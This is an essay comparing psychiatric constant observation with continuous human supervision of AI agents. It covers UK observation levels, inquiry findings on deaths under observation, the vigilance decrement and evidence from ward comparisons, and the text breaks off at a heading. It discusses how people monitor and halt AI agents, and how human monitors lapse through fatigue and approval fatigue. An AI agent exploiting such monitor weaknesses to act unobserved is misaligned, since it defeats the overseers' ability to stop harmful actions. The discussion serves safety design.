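# Constant observation of high-risk people as a precedent for continuous human supervision of AI agents

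## What constant observation is, and what it would mean for an AI agent

Constant observation means keeping one person within sight or arm's reach of a staff member at all times, usually because that person may harm themselves or someone else. Hospitals also call it continuous, one-to-one or special observation. Jails and prisons use a version called suicide watch, in which staff constantly or frequently observe a prisoner they believe is at risk of suicide.

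Psychiatric nurses have carried out constant observation for decades, although the evidence that it prevents harm is weak and it is known to burden patients and staff. AI agents are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions with little step-by-step instruction. One way to keep an agent from doing damage is continuous human supervision, in which a person reviews its actions for as long as it runs and can stop it. Hospitals have long experience of something similar, since they pay one person to watch another continuously in case of a rare and serious act.

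### Levels of observation

British psychiatric wards have traditionally assigned each patient a level of observation and adjusted it as the risk changed. The best-known scale dates from 1999, when a committee advising the Department of Health published guidance for nurses. *Special Observations in the Care of Psychiatric Inpatients* (Chu, 2016) describes its four levels. Under general observation, the minimum for everyone, staff know where the patient is. Under intermittent observation, someone checks on the patient at least once every 15 to 30 minutes. "Within eyesight" means that staff keep the patient in view all the time, and "within arm's length" means that a nurse stays very close. Only the last two levels count as constant observation.

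Staff can intervene faster when they stay within arm's length of a patient than when they only keep the patient in sight. RDaSH's *Supportive therapeutic observation policy*, which applies in an NHS trust (a local health service organisation) in the north of England, reserves arm's-length observation for patients at the highest risk, so that staff can intervene at once. If the patient may harm other people, at least two members of staff observe them together.

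NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, renamed the levels in its 2015 guideline on violence and aggression. It merged the eyesight and arm's-length levels into "continuous observation" and added a level above it, in which two or three staff keep the patient in view and at least one stays within arm's length. Trusts that have agreed a local policy may keep their own definitions, and some do. RDaSH still uses the four older names, while Sheffield Health and Social Care (2025) sets its top level at two arm lengths.

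Northern Ireland has two levels of observation, general and continuous. The Public Health Agency's *Regional Guideline on the Use of Observation and Therapeutic Engagement* (2011) leaves out intermittent observation because a national inquiry had recommended that wards abandon the practice, after a number of inpatients died by suicide while on it. A trust may still record where patients are every 15 or 30 minutes, but it must do so for everyone on general observation, and staff may not treat these checks as extra protection for one patient.

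Scotland tried to abolish observation levels. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *From Observation to Intervention* (2019) set out to end constant observation in its existing form by March 2019 and told wards to stop giving patients an observation status. Staff were to adjust the amount of therapy, activity and contact to suit each patient. Keeping staff with a patient all the time is called "continuous intervention", which wards should use briefly and as a last resort. NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde's *EQIA*, an equality assessment of the local policy, limits it to persistent high risks that staff cannot manage safely in another way. Much of the old work continues under the new name, though. When the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland (2025) visited Mayfield Ward, which admits adults with a learning disability, all nine patients were under continuous intervention. Constant staff presence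 was therefore normal on that ward, but a single specialist ward is little evidence about Scotland as a whole.

The United States has no national scale of this kind. Each hospital writes its own policy within the requirements of regulators and accrediting bodies. The usual terms are one-to-one observation, line-of-sight observation and 15-minute checks. In general hospitals, the observer is often a "sitter", an aide whose only task for the shift is to stay with the patient.

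The British terms line up roughly as follows.

| What staff do | 1999 guidance | NICE, 2015 | Northern Ireland, 2011 | Scotland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know where the patient is | General | Low-level intermittent (a check every 30 to 60 minutes) | General (a record at least hourly) | No status |
| Check every 15 to 30 minutes | Intermittent | High-level intermittent | No separate level | No status |
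| Keep the patient in sight | Within eyesight | Continuous | Continuous, within eyesight | Continuous intervention |
| Stay within arm's reach | Within arm's length | Continuous, or multiprofessional continuous with two or three staff | Continuous, within arm's length | Continuous intervention |

### The 1998 survey

The 1999 scale was a response to inconsistency between trusts. *Suicide and self-harm in inpatient psychiatric units* (Bowers, Gournay and Duffy, 2000) reports a questionnaire sent in July 1998 to the directors of nursing at 27 NHS trusts, randomly sampled from across England and Wales. Twenty-four replied, and replies from an earlier pilot brought the number of trusts compared to 26. Only two of these used the same words for their levels of observation.

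Trusts also used the same terms to mean different things. Level 1 was the closest watch in some trusts and the loosest in others. "Close" observation meant a check every 15 minutes in one place and a nurse's constant presence in another. One trust called its levels red, orange and blue. Directors' answers often differed from their own trust's written policy, and one trust had three policies in force at once. Agency nurses, who work in many hospitals and often do the observing, had to learn the terms used at each. A nurse who thought "close" meant 15-minute checks could mistakenly leave a patient alone for that long on a ward where it meant constant presence.

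Bowers and colleagues also found that 12% of trusts could not supply a written policy and that 46% kept no central record of how much observation they used. The trusts without a central record could not say what observation cost them or why one ward used more of it than another.

The survey was small and is now old. As Chu points out, senior managers answered it, so it tells us more about policy than about what happened on wards. But the problem it described remained after the guidance meant to fix it. In August 2025 NHS England's *Enhanced therapeutic observation and care*, a guide for trusts writing their own policies, still said there was no universally agreed definition and told each trust to settle on one locally.

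Bowers and colleagues used "constant observation" more broadly, for any level above general observation that a ward assigned to a particular worker. Their figures below therefore include some patients on intermittent checks.

### Who is watched, and why

Suicide and self-harm are the main reasons for constant observation. At least nine in ten of the trusts in the survey used it for them. Between 80% and 89% used it for aggressive behaviour and to prevent absconding (leaving the ward without permission). Fewer than half used it for patients at risk of falls or prone to wandering.

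The reasons for constant observation vary by ward. Chu cites a comparison in which staff on secure units, which hold patients who may be dangerous to others, gave assault and threats of assault as their chief reasons, while staff on a general psychiatric unit stressed suicidal intent. On wards for older people, the purpose may be to monitor physical health and prevent falls. Nurses also told researchers that they respond mainly to a patient's current behavior and much less to the patient's history, so observation tends to begin after something has already alarmed the staff.

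In older studies reviewed by Bowers and colleagues, between 3% and 13% of psychiatric admissions involved some form of raised observation. Three groups stood out: young men with schizophrenia whom staff judged a suicide risk or whose behaviour was difficult, older women with depression who were at risk of suicide, and people with personality disorder. Directors of nursing estimated that a typical spell of observation lasted 72 hours. Spells usually lasted from three or four hours to ten days, but in rare cases they lasted up to 100 days. These durations are informed guesses, since nearly half of the trusts kept no central records.

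General hospitals now use constant observation for a much wider group. Calderdale and Huddersfield NHS Foundation Trust tells patients and families that someone may need it because of dementia, delirium, alcohol withdrawal, a risk of falls, or pulling at medical equipment. Many of these patients intend no harm to anyone. NHS England reports growing demand and attributes most of it to an ageing population with more complicated needs.

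### What the observer is supposed to do

Under NHS England's *Enhanced Therapeutic Observations and Care programme*, the observer is typically a healthcare support worker, a registered nurse or a registered mental health nurse. Every trust in the 1998 survey allowed qualified nurses to observe at any level. A quarter also allowed student nurses to carry out all levels, but a third barred them entirely. Just over half allowed family members to take some part. Northern Ireland's guideline prefers registered mental health nurses because the work calls for expertise. It lets a senior nurse delegate the work to someone without that registration, but holds the senior nurse answerable for the choice.

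NICE asks observers to engage with the patient as well as watch them, to listen, and to convey that they value the person. Before they start, observers should know the patient's history and risks, the ward's hazards and its emergency procedures. Staff should tell the patient why they are under observation, how long it is likely to last and what has to change for it to stop. No one should observe for more than two hours at a time. In Northern Ireland, the observer also writes an hourly summary of the care given.

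Healthcare Improvement Scotland's guidance goes furthest on this point. It tells staff to be "with or alongside" the patient and, in most cases, rules out the familiar arrangement in which the patient stays in a room and a member of staff sits outside the door. The reasoning is that a nurse whom the patient trusts may hear about a suicidal thought before the patient acts on it, and may help make it less pressing, so watching closely in silence is only part of the job.

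Starting observation is easier than ending it. In half of the trusts that Bowers and colleagues surveyed, a qualified nurse could start it without a doctor, but 63% required doctors and nurses to decide together to end it. Similarly, in Northern Ireland any member of the clinical team may raise the level in an emergency, but lowering it takes a joint assessment by a senior nurse and a psychiatrist or their deputy. The rules are stricter for stopping because a patient may die if observation ends too early, whereas continuing it unnecessarily takes up staff time and intrudes on the patient's privacy. To keep observation from going on longer than needed, official guidance calls for a review every day in Northern Ireland and after the first 8 to 12 hours in Scotland. Wards also plan a step-down, in which they observe the patient less closely as risk falls. Bowers and colleagues doubted that intermittent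 checks could reliably prevent harm, because serious harm can happen between checks, but they thought wards probably needed them as a halfway stage.

### AI agents and three ways to supervise them

An AI agent can take actions, whereas a chatbot only replies with text. The agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it. Other software turns some of the model's output into actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. It then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. For example, an agent asked to fix a fault in a piece of software may read dozens of files, change several, run the tests, find that they fail and try again, all without further instruction. Most of these steps are harmless or easy to reverse,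 but a few, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending a payment, can do harm and are hard to reverse.

A person can supervise this in three ways, and in practice people combine them.

The person can approve each action. The agent asks for permission at an approval prompt and waits until the person allows or refuses the step. A slow supervisor only delays the work, but an inattentive one lets harm through by approving steps without reading them.

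The person can watch the agent's actions live on a screen and halt it. The agent continues unless they do. A slow reaction matters a great deal, because the person has to notice a bad step and stop it before it takes effect.

A person can instead review the agent's records afterwards. Agents usually leave a log of what they did, so a reviewer can find mistakes and fix what can be fixed, but the review comes too late to prevent the first instance of any harm.

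Live watching is the form of supervision that resembles constant observation. In both cases, the patient or agent can act without the observer's consent, and safety depends on a person noticing a rare event in time to interrupt it. The power to stop an agent serves the same purpose as a nurse staying within arm's reach of a patient. Without it, the observer could see a harmful action but not interrupt it.

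Approval prompts and log review have looser counterparts on a ward. An approval prompt is like a patient's request for escorted leave, which staff grant or refuse before the patient goes out. Reading an agent's log is like reading the nursing notes after an incident. Intermittent observation is like a supervisor who checks a running agent every 15 minutes and may find a problem under way or already complete.

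### What a precedent could supply

Whether constant observation in hospitals and prisons is a useful precedent for continuous human supervision of AI agents depends on what "precedent" means, and it can mean three things here.

A precedent can be evidence that a method works. If constant observation reliably prevented suicide and self-harm on wards, that would be some reason to expect it to prevent harm by AI agents, provided it worked for reasons that apply to both. If it worked mainly because patients came to trust their nurses, its success would be little evidence that a person watching a screen could prevent harm by an agent.

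A precedent can also be a warning about burdens. Hospitals have some experience of how prolonged observation affects the observer, the person observed and the staffing budget. Some of these burdens might recur with AI agents and others could not, and we can judge which without first settling whether observation prevents harm.

It can also mean a model of how to organise the work. The two-hour limit, the briefing before a shift, the fixed review dates and the rule about who may end the watch all address practical problems that anyone who sets people to watch agents will face in some form. Such a rule may be worth copying even if the evidence for observation as a whole is poor. But a rule that depends on the pace at which people act may not transfer to agents, even if it comes from a ward where observation works well.

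## How constant observation is carried out and where it fails

Constant observation prevents harm only if staff get several steps right. They must choose the right patient to observe, find someone to watch them and keep that observer's attention on the patient. The observer must recognise danger and act in time. Observers must pass on what they know when they change over, and the clinical team must decide when to end the observation. A mistake at any step can leave a patient unprotected, even if the other steps go well.

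### The deaths studied in 2015

Much of what we know about these mistakes comes from investigations of deaths. The National Confidential Inquiry, a research programme at the University of Manchester, collects information on suicides by mental health patients across the UK. Its 2015 report, *In-patient Suicide Under Observation*, identified 124 inpatients who died by suicide while under observation from 2006 to 2012, about 18 a year. Of these, 113 were under intermittent observation and 11 under constant observation. The researchers also had the hospitals' incident reports for 84 of the deaths.

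The deaths tended to happen when staff did not follow procedure, for instance by leaving too long between checks. The Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into deaths of mental health patients in Essex, reviewed these findings with an expert witness. Staff were often distracted by something else on the ward, short of colleagues, or working in a building that made patients hard to see. The risk seemed to rise at busy times such as 7 to 9 a.m. In half of the deaths examined, the observer was less experienced or probably did not know the patient, as with many healthcare assistants and agency staff. The incident reports also described confused handovers, falsified observation records and patients who left the ward.

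*Suicide by mental health in-patients under observation* (Flynn, Nyathi and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same research programme, reports five deaths under constant observation instead of 11 because it covers only England and Wales. Its total for all levels of observation is 113, which is easy to confuse with the 113 deaths under intermittent observation in the UK study.

Subtracting one set of figures from the other leaves 11 deaths in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Six of them occurred under constant observation, a much larger share than in England and Wales. One possible reason is that fewer patients in Scotland and Northern Ireland were on intermittent checks, which Northern Ireland's 2011 guideline left out. But 11 deaths are too few to support much of a conclusion.

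The 2015 study examined only failures and had no comparison group, as the researchers acknowledged. If healthcare assistants and agency staff carry out half of all observation, we would expect them to be observing in half of the deaths even if they were as good at it as experienced nurses. Similarly, the large number of deaths under intermittent observation partly reflects how many patients are on it. The study can show how observation failed in cases that ended in death, but not how often the same lapses happen without harm or how much each one raises the risk.

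### Choosing whom to watch

On a psychiatric ward, the nurse who admits the patient usually makes the first decision about observation. Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse from Cumbria, told the Lampard Inquiry that this nurse should take a spoken handover from whoever is sending the patient, read the latest risk assessment and meet the patient. She said the nurse should also talk, if possible, to the family, who may have been keeping watch at home for days.

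In practice, Archibald said, nurses have very little time to read the records, because a new patient often arrives soon after the last one leaves. Some patients arrive by ambulance with almost no information, and she would place them under constant observation until staff knew more. She had also seen nurses put patients on intermittent checks unnecessarily, especially on a first admission, and said some nurses were more inclined to do this than others.

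More time and better records would help, but the underlying problem is that nobody predicts suicide well. *Suicide risk assessment among psychiatric inpatients* (Large, Myles and colleagues, 2017) pooled 18 studies of models that sort inpatients into a high-risk group and everyone else. Most of the models used a history of suicidal behaviour and signs of depression. The odds of suicide were about seven times higher in the high-risk group, so the categories do help predict suicide.

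The models still missed many of the people who died. They had labelled 53.1% of those who died by suicide as high-risk (the pooled sensitivity) and correctly left 84.2% of the other patients out of the high-risk group (the specificity). In some studies the high-risk label was no use, while in others it was associated with odds of suicide dozens of times higher. Large and colleagues concluded that such models are not a suitable basis for clinical decisions about inpatients.

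A specificity of 84% produces a huge number of false alarms when the event is rare. *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026) puts the average rate of inpatient suicide in 2013–2023 at 5.7 per 10,000 admissions, or 57 per 100,000. This is the base rate, the frequency of the event before we know anything about the individual patient. If we apply the pooled figures at this rate, the models would sort 100,000 admissions to British wards roughly as follows.

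| | Die by suicide | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 30 | 15,791 | 15,821 |
| Not labelled high-risk | 27 | 84,152 | 84,179 |
| Total | 57 | 99,943 | 100,000 |

The first column comes from the sensitivity, because 53.1% of 57 is about 30. The false alarms come from the specificity, because the models wrongly label as high-risk 15.8% of the 99,943 patients who do not die by suicide. About one in 520 of the patients labelled high-risk, or 0.19%, would die by suicide. Nearly half of the deaths would be among patients not labelled high-risk. In the six studies that allowed Large and colleagues to measure the proportion of high-risk patients who died by suicide directly, it was 0.43%, probably higher than in the worked example because suicide was more common in those samples.

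The base rate comes from wards that were already trying to keep patients alive, so some of the "false alarms" may be people who would have died if staff had not acted. But even if wards prevented nine deaths for every one that happened, making the true base rate ten times higher, about 98% of the high-risk labels would still be false alarms. With a much better model, one with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, about 95% of the people labelled high-risk at the observed base rate would still not die by suicide.

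The calculation applies to suicide during an admission, and to models that sort patients into broad categories. Self-harm, aggression and falls are far more common than suicide, so a warning about one of them will be right more often. A nurse who starts constant observation because a patient has just tried to harm themselves has more evidence than a diagnosis and a history. The figures do not measure how accurately nurses in that position judge the risk over the next few hours.

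But they fit a wider pattern. In *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016) found that suicide risk assessment had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79% among psychiatric patients more generally, and had not improved over time.

Clinicians' own judgements also miss many deaths. Appleby and colleagues found that, among UK patients who died by suicide in 2013–2023 within a year of contact with mental health services, clinicians had judged the immediate risk to be low or absent at the last contact in 81% of cases. Only 5% of these patients were inpatients, so the figure is weak evidence about ward staff in particular. The judgements may still have been informative. If clinicians judged 95% of all patients to be at low risk, for example, the other 5% would account for 19% of the deaths, nearly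 four times their share. But a service that watched only the people it considered high-risk would still miss most of those who died.

### Assigning an observer

Once staff decide that someone needs watching, they have to find a person to do it. Hospitals often fail to find anyone, particularly in emergency departments, where patients in crisis may wait for hours.

The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the professional body for emergency doctors in the UK, audited the observation of at-risk patients in emergency departments between 2022 and 2025. Its standard was that patients should be observed throughout their stay if they were at medium or high risk of self-harm or of leaving. Nation.Cymru's *New data finds around half of high-risk mental health patients not properly observed* reports that departments appropriately observed 29.1% of these patients in 2023, 42.8% in 2024 and 48.6% in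 2025. Despite this large improvement, departments still failed to meet the standard in 2025 for just over half of the patients they had identified as being at risk.

The figure also fell below 35% in early December 2025, one of the busiest times of the year, as we would expect if observation depends on having staff to spare. The audit measured whether staff observed patients, but not how many patients came to harm because nobody was watching. Many decisions about risk also appear to have been based on limited information, since staff asked only 51.8% of patients who came in after self-harm about further thoughts or plans of it.

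Psychiatric wards usually find an observer, but that person may be a stranger to the patient. The Lampard Inquiry heard that an Essex ward had ten staff on duty the day a 27-year-old patient died in 2022, but only three of them regularly worked there. Three patients needed constant observation, one of them by two people, which took up at least four of the ten staff. Another five patients were on intermittent checks, and the woman who died was on the lowest level of observation.

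Archibald thought that ten people who knew the ward and its patients could have provided good care, so she was cautious about concluding that the ward needed more staff. She thought competence and the mix of skills mattered as well as numbers. She also pointed out that patients under close observation tend to get the most attention, so the others may get less than they should. Constant observation can therefore make one patient safer while leaving fewer staff to notice that another is getting worse.

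Some temporary staff also cannot log in to the electronic records, or do not know where to find things in them. Permanent staff then have to look after their temporary colleagues as well as the patients. Patients are less likely to tell a stranger that they are distressed, Archibald said, and some hold back because the regular staff look too busy.

Training has often been minimal, even for permanent staff. Before NHS England's programme on enhanced observation began in 2024, Archibald knew of no national training requirement. A new member of staff might read the policy, sign a declaration that they had read it, and shadow a more experienced colleague until someone considered them competent. New staff trained this way learn the ward's existing practice, including its bad habits. Archibald wanted classroom teaching and simulation for everyone who works on inpatient wards, including doctors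 and staff who had observed patients for years.

### Keeping attention on the person

An observer can be in the right place without watching the patient. Archibald called the practice of the early 2000s "custodial". She said staff commonly sat at the bedroom door while the patient was inside, and were usually reading or talking to a colleague. The arrangement reassured the clinical team because the patient was officially under constant watch.

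Some observers have fallen asleep. A former ward manager in Essex told the same inquiry that staff had slept at work throughout her career, although it was less common now, according to a summary of her evidence by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2026). Long shifts make this more likely. Archibald described staff working 14 hours a day, sometimes on consecutive days, and said that rotas and time spent observing strongly affected quality.

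ELFT (2026), an NHS trust in east London, found that patients and colleagues frequently interrupt staff who are carrying out observations. Late admissions, ward rounds at short notice, broken laptops and monitors with flat batteries also disrupt the work. Some of these observations seem to be physical health checks, which are a different task from sitting with one patient. But the same staff often do both, and they can't watch patients while they look for a working blood pressure monitor.

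Even a rested observer with no interruptions will probably become less attentive with time. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they have studied it since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed targets late in a watch. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one small step each second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour the pointer made a double step, and they had to respond. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that. The decline largely disappeared when people alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

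Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. People may become worse at telling the signal apart from everything else, or they may see it as well as before but become less willing to respond when unsure. In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of the apparent loss of perceptual ability was an artefact of how researchers had calculated it. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani tested these explanations with 99 young adults and found some loss of perceptual ability, more reluctance to respond and more frequent lapses of attention.

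If observers notice something but hesitate to raise the alarm, a ward could help by telling them that false alarms are welcome, but this would do little for observers whose minds have wandered.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without a long watch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. After a long run of images with nothing in them, people answer "no" sooner and with less evidence. A person reviewing an AI agent's requests may face a similar problem, called approval fatigue, after a long series of harmless requests.

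Fleck and Mitroff disputed this result in 2007. They suspected that people often noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key out of habit. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. In 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe repeated the test with harder images and found that people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. So hasty responses explain some of the effect, particularly when the target is easy to see, but not all of it.

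The effect of rarity seems to hold up better outside the laboratory than the effect of time on task, at least among professionals who read breast X-rays. In 2013 Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe put the same set of X-rays into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and into a test in which half of the cases were cancers. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the test. A 2016 trial led by Sian Taylor-Phillips, with more than a million women in England, tested a way to counter the vigilance decrement. Two readers examine each woman's X-rays, and in the trial the second reader went through the batch in a different order, so that the two would not both be tired when they reached the same cases. The change made almost no difference to detection rates.

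It is uncertain how far these laboratory findings apply to wards. An observer who talks to a patient, plays cards with them or helps them eat has a more engaging task than someone watching a dial, and knows that a life may depend on it. But the events on a ward are much rarer than the targets in these experiments. Most observers will never see a patient attempt suicide during their shift, so they learn from nearly all of their experience to expect nothing to happen. The findings are good reason to expect lapses on wards, but we cannot use them to estimate how many.

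NICE limits an unbroken spell of observation to two hours, which is as long as Mackworth's whole session. Most of the decline in his watchers' performance had happened by the end of the first hour. The limit may well prevent exhaustion, but if ward observers decline about as fast, two hours is too long to keep them at their best.

### Recognising danger

Looking at a patient is not enough to tell how they are. A patient sitting quietly on a bed may be calm or in despair, and the observer often has to ask to find out. Archibald distinguishes observation, which lets staff know where someone was at a given time, from engagement, through which they learn how the person is.

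On some wards, observers watch patients without talking to them. In 2026 a coroner, an official who investigates unexplained deaths, criticised the checks on Ellis Ward, a psychiatric ward. According to a copy of the coroner's report on InquestIQ, it appeared from the written logs that staff made no attempt to engage with patients most of the time. A healthcare assistant doing an intermittent check might see a patient in the corridor and just write down that they were pacing. The hourly general checks seemed to be "no more than a headcount". The healthcare assistants' evidence at the inquest appeared to confirm this, and the coroner thought that little had changed since September 2023.

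The coroner criticised intermittent and general checks, so the criticism does not directly concern constant observation. But the same problem could easily arise there, since an observer can keep a patient in view all day without learning anything about their state of mind. Pacing, for example, may signal rising agitation in one patient and be a habit in another. An observer who has known the patient for two weeks may be able to tell the difference, but an agency worker on a first shift probably cannot.

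Observers also need to know what they are looking for. The National Confidential Inquiry's 2015 study found that staff often did not see the purpose of observing a patient, or how it fitted into the wider plan for managing the risk. Archibald thought this was because they had not read or did not understand the patient's care plan. In her view, a plan should set out the reasons for observation, the risks, what staff should do if the patient becomes distressed, and what would justify a higher or lower level of observation.

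Night checks are especially difficult because staff have to confirm that a patient is safe and well without waking them, often through a window in a heavy door. Archibald said that patients sometimes report lying awake all night when staff recorded them as asleep from 10 o'clock. Both may be honest, because a person lying still in the dark looks asleep. Some wards now use cameras that measure pulse and breathing to help with these checks.

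The records are a weak guide to what staff saw. The falsified entries in the 2015 study described checks that had not taken place. Even an accurate entry, such as "Corridor – pacing", does not show whether the observer spoke to the patient. An audit that only confirms that every box is filled in would therefore pass a ward where observers hardly spoke to patients.

### Acting in time

An observer who recognises danger must be able to act on it, and being close by is not always enough. NICE's definition of continuous observation also requires immediate access to other staff, since one person may be unable to stop a patient safely or may need to call for help while staying in the room.

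Hospitals differ on how many observers the highest level needs. The Essex trust's 2023 policy requires one member of staff to stay within arm's length, and more if the risk calls for it. On Archibald's wards, the highest level usually means two observers. She told the Lampard Inquiry that one person could be enough for some risks, such as a fall, but that two were safer if staff might have to restrain someone. So the right number depends on what the observers may have to do, as well as on whether they can see the patient.

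Intermittent observation has a more basic weakness, because the observer is usually elsewhere when danger arises. Ward staff used to check patients at fixed intervals. In roughly the last eight years, Archibald said, they have moved towards a set number of checks at irregular times within the hour, because patients could predict the old pattern. But irregular timing makes some gaps longer. She thought regular checks suit patients who need help with eating or are at risk of falling, while irregular checks suit patients for whom predictable timing is a risk.

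The building also affects how safe observation is. General hospitals do not design their wards for patients at risk of self-harm, so a psychiatric patient who needs medical treatment may move to a ward with more hazards and staff less experienced in observation. The same observer at the same distance may then have less time to react. Archibald advised reassessing the patient after every such move, because a level of observation that was safe on one ward may not be safe on another.

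### Handing over

No one person can watch a patient around the clock, so constant observation depends on frequent handovers. Under NICE's two-hour limit, a patient needs at least 12 spells of observation a day, or 36 over the 72 hours that nursing directors gave as the typical duration in the 1998 survey. Half-hour spells like those in Mackworth's experiment would keep observers more alert but would require four times as many handovers. At each handover, the outgoing observer may fail to pass on something important, such as a remark the patient made an hour earlier. The incident reports in the 2015 study described confusion during handovers.

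Handovers become more complicated when the level of observation changes during the day. The Lampard Inquiry examined the case of a 16-year-old who died in 2021. Her plan called for constant observation whenever she was alone and intermittent checks when she was with other people. This was a reasonable way to give her some relief from being watched, but staff had to raise the level each time she left a group. On the day she died, she returned to her bedroom alone and no one began constant observation.

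Her mother said in a statement that all the staff had heard about the plan at the shift handover, which would mean that it failed even though they knew about it. Archibald could not identify a single cause, but listed poor communication during the shift, an inadequate handover of information about risk, competing demands, staffing pressure and unfamiliarity with the girl's needs as possible contributors. When the observation level depends on where the patient is, everyone who might open a door has to remember the rule and someone has to be free to take over at once, whereas a fixed level requires one observer to stay with one patient.

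Even more information can be lost when a patient moves between hospitals. Another patient, aged 28, died in January 2019, the day after she moved to a ward in Basildon. Her brothers told the inquiry that she had been under constant observation before the move, that no staff member came with her, and that the consultants did not speak to each other. Patient Safety Learning reports that the former Basildon ward manager had raised concerns about transfers before this death and could not recall anyone acting on them.

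The Lampard Inquiry has made no findings yet and is due to report in 2028, according to Patient Safety Learning. Archibald based her account of these deaths on case summaries, families' statements and earlier investigations. Because it covers only cases that ended in death, her account, like the 2015 study, cannot show how often similar handovers go wrong without harming anyone.

### Deciding when to stop

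The patient who moved to Basildon also shows how a decision to reduce observation can go wrong. According to her brothers' statement, the new ward put her on four checks an hour when she arrived. The next day it reduced this to general observation because there had been no incidents for 24 hours. No consultant psychiatrist reassessed her risk.

A quiet day is weak evidence that someone is safe. Serious incidents are uncommon on any single day even among high-risk patients, and a patient may have been quiet because someone was watching. Archibald said she would be surprised to see a new ward lower the observation level so soon, unless its staff already knew the patient well. Good practice would be to keep the existing level while the new team made its own assessment and talked to the old team. She gave no fixed period, but it has to be long enough to see how the patient does over time and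 no longer than necessary, because observation is intrusive.

Staff in the 2015 study thought the decision to start or stop observation also depended partly on staffing and resources. Archibald disagreed, saying that in her experience wards did not reduce observation for lack of staff, though she then added that they "shouldn't". Flynn and colleagues recommended that clinical need determine the level of observation, which suggests they thought resources sometimes did.

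The safest way to end constant observation is usually to step down to intermittent checks. Archibald recalled that nurses once generally felt these checks did not save lives, because of the gaps between them, but she has come to think the gaps can help a patient recover. A patient who stays safe for 15 minutes can try 30, and staff learn something from each attempt that they could not learn while sitting beside the patient. Archibald acknowledged that there was limited evidence that intermittent checks prevent suicide on their own, and saw them as useful only alongside other treatment.

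Staff eventually have to let patients leave the ward unobserved. Appleby and colleagues found that, of the inpatients who died by suicide in 2013–2023, 41% died on the ward, 49% had left it with staff agreement, and 9% had left without agreement or failed to return. Better observation on the ward could not have directly prevented the deaths elsewhere, but better judgement about whether patients were ready to leave might have.

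The risk continues after discharge. In the same period, there were 13.9 suicides within three months for every 10,000 discharges, more than twice the inpatient rate per admission. The risk was highest in the first two weeks. Services in England must now contact patients within 72 hours of discharge. The most common days for suicide in the first week have since moved from the third and fifth after discharge to the fourth and sixth. The numbers are small, about 20 deaths on each of the new peak days over four years, but Appleby and colleagues worry that early contact may have delayed some deaths without preventing them.

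## Whether constant observation prevents suicide and self-harm in hospitals

Researchers lack good evidence that constant observation prevents harm in hospitals, which would be the most direct support hospitals could offer for continuous supervision. Researchers have mainly compared wards that use a lot of observation with wards that use little, and constant observation was not associated with less self-harm. But these comparisons are too weak to show that it makes no difference, and reviewers have found no trial that could settle the question.

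### Comparing wards

The largest study, City-128, covered 136 acute psychiatric wards in England, which mostly admit adults in crisis straight from the community. For *Relationship between service ecology, special observation and self-harm during acute in-patient care*, Bowers, Whittington and colleagues (2008) spent six months asking the nurses in charge to complete a checklist at the end of every shift. They received more than 45,000, about two-thirds of the possible total. The nurses recorded self-harm in 8.7% of shifts, and the great majority of it was so minor that death was impossible or very unlikely.

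The researchers then estimated how the odds of self-harm during a shift varied with the amount of observation, adjusting for differences in the patients admitted, the staff on duty, the building and other incidents on the ward. They found no significant association between constant observation and self-harm. But an increase in intermittent observation of one standard deviation (a measure of how much shifts typically differed, here about 2.4 more uses per shift on a 20-bed ward) was associated with 17% lower odds of self-harm. The odds of more serious self-harm were 13% lower, though the margin of error ran from 1% to 23%.

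This surprised the researchers, because nurses had told them in earlier interviews that intermittent checks did not work. Simpson and Bowers (2007), in *Observing and engaging new ways to reduce self harm and suicide*, guessed that the checks help by bringing nurses out onto the ward, where patients can see and approach them. Some of the other results fit this explanation. The odds of more serious self-harm were 46% lower for each standard deviation increase in a ward's planned activities (about seven extra sessions a week). Self-harm was also slightly less common when more qualified nurses were on duty.

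The association could also have other explanations. For example, if staff respond to self-harm by moving a patient from intermittent to constant observation, the checklist for that shift may show an incident and fewer patients on intermittent checks. Intermittent checks would then look protective even if they had no effect.

A similar problem could hide a benefit of constant observation. Suppose one ward rarely uses constant observation and has ten incidents of self-harm a month. A second ward admits more patients at risk and would have 20 incidents without constant observation, but it uses it heavily and prevents half of them. Both wards record ten incidents, so a comparison finds no relationship, even though observation prevents ten incidents a month on the second ward. Bowers and colleagues raised this possibility. They had expected to see more self-harm where constant observation was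 common, since self-harm is the usual reason for starting it, and were surprised not to.

Constant observation could also reduce self-harm and still increase the number of recorded incidents, because an observer who stays with a patient all day will notice minor self-harm that staff elsewhere on the ward would miss.

Following the same wards over time avoids some of these problems, because each ward is compared with itself. Chu cites a longitudinal study of 16 acute wards in three London hospitals, based on two and a half years of official records. It also found no significant relationship between constant observation and self-harm. Constant observation became less common over that time, and self-harm did not decline. The researchers concluded that wards could use less constant observation without making patients less safe.

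That conclusion is too strong for the data. The official records showed self-harm in only 7% of ward-weeks, or roughly 150 of about 2,080 if every ward supplied data throughout. With so few incidents, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The records also seem to have left out a lot of self-harm. On wards with three shifts a day, the City-128 rate equals nearly two shifts with self-harm per ward every week. The two studies covered different wards and years, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. And if staff started observation in response to self-harm, that could mask a preventive effect within a ward, just as it could between wards.

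### Following individual patients

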